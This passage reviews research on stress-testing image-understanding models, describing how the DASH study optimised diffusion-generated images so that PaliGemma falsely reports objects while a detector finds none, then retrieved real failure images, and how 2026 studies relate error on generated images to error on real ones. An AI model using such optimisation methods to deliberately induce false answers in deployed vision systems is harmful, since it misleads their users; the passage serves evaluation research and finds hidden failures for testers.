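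Much larger evidence comes from models that answer questions about images. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, looked for images in which such a model claims to see an object that isn't there. They optimised the inputs of a one-step diffusion model to minimise

$$-\log p_{\text{model}}(\text{yes}) \;-\; \log\big(1 - p_{\text{detector}}(\text{object})\big)$$

The first term makes the model answer "yes" when asked whether the image contains an object such as a leopard. The second keeps a separate object detector from finding that object, so that the search doesn't simply produce a picture of a leopard. The detector plays the same role as the auxiliary classifier in Song and colleagues' attack.

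Augustin and colleagues used each generated image to find similar real ones in a web collection of billions of images. They kept those that also fooled the model and in which the detector found no object, then searched for more images like them. With PaliGemma as the model and 380 kinds of object, this produced 221,700 real images in 3,895 groups. One group showed beads that PaliGemma took for a leopard.

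The image collection was so large that any search would find some failures, so the researchers also searched with text descriptions written by a language model. That search found 99,300 images in 1,892 groups. For the two other models tested, searching with the optimised images also found more failures than searching with the descriptions, about 1.6 and 1.7 times as many. This is good evidence that optimising a generated image can lead to real failures that a tester would otherwise miss.

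The labels are also fairly accurate. The researchers checked ten of the real images for each object and found that 5.2% contained the object and 7.8% were ambiguous, so about 87% were genuine mistakes. But they did not test a classifier with a fixed list of classes, and a generated image only had to lead to similar photographs, not match one exactly.

Two studies from 2026 help show whether error rates on generated images carry over to real ones, although both used classifiers trained on generated images. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026), a ResNet-50 trained on images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 79.6% on new images from the same generator and 45.5% on real ones. When trained on images from Qwen, a newer generator, it scored 97.9% and 9.9%. A newer generator can therefore produce a test that is easier and less like the real task.

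*When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) found that the two error rates are still correlated for a given generator. Across 90 classifiers of big cats and bears for each of four generators, the error on generated images explained up to 92% of the variation in the error on real ones. A tester might therefore be able to rank classifiers using images from one generator, even though the error rates would be wrong. Neither study measured this directly for classifiers trained on photographs, which most classifiers under test are.
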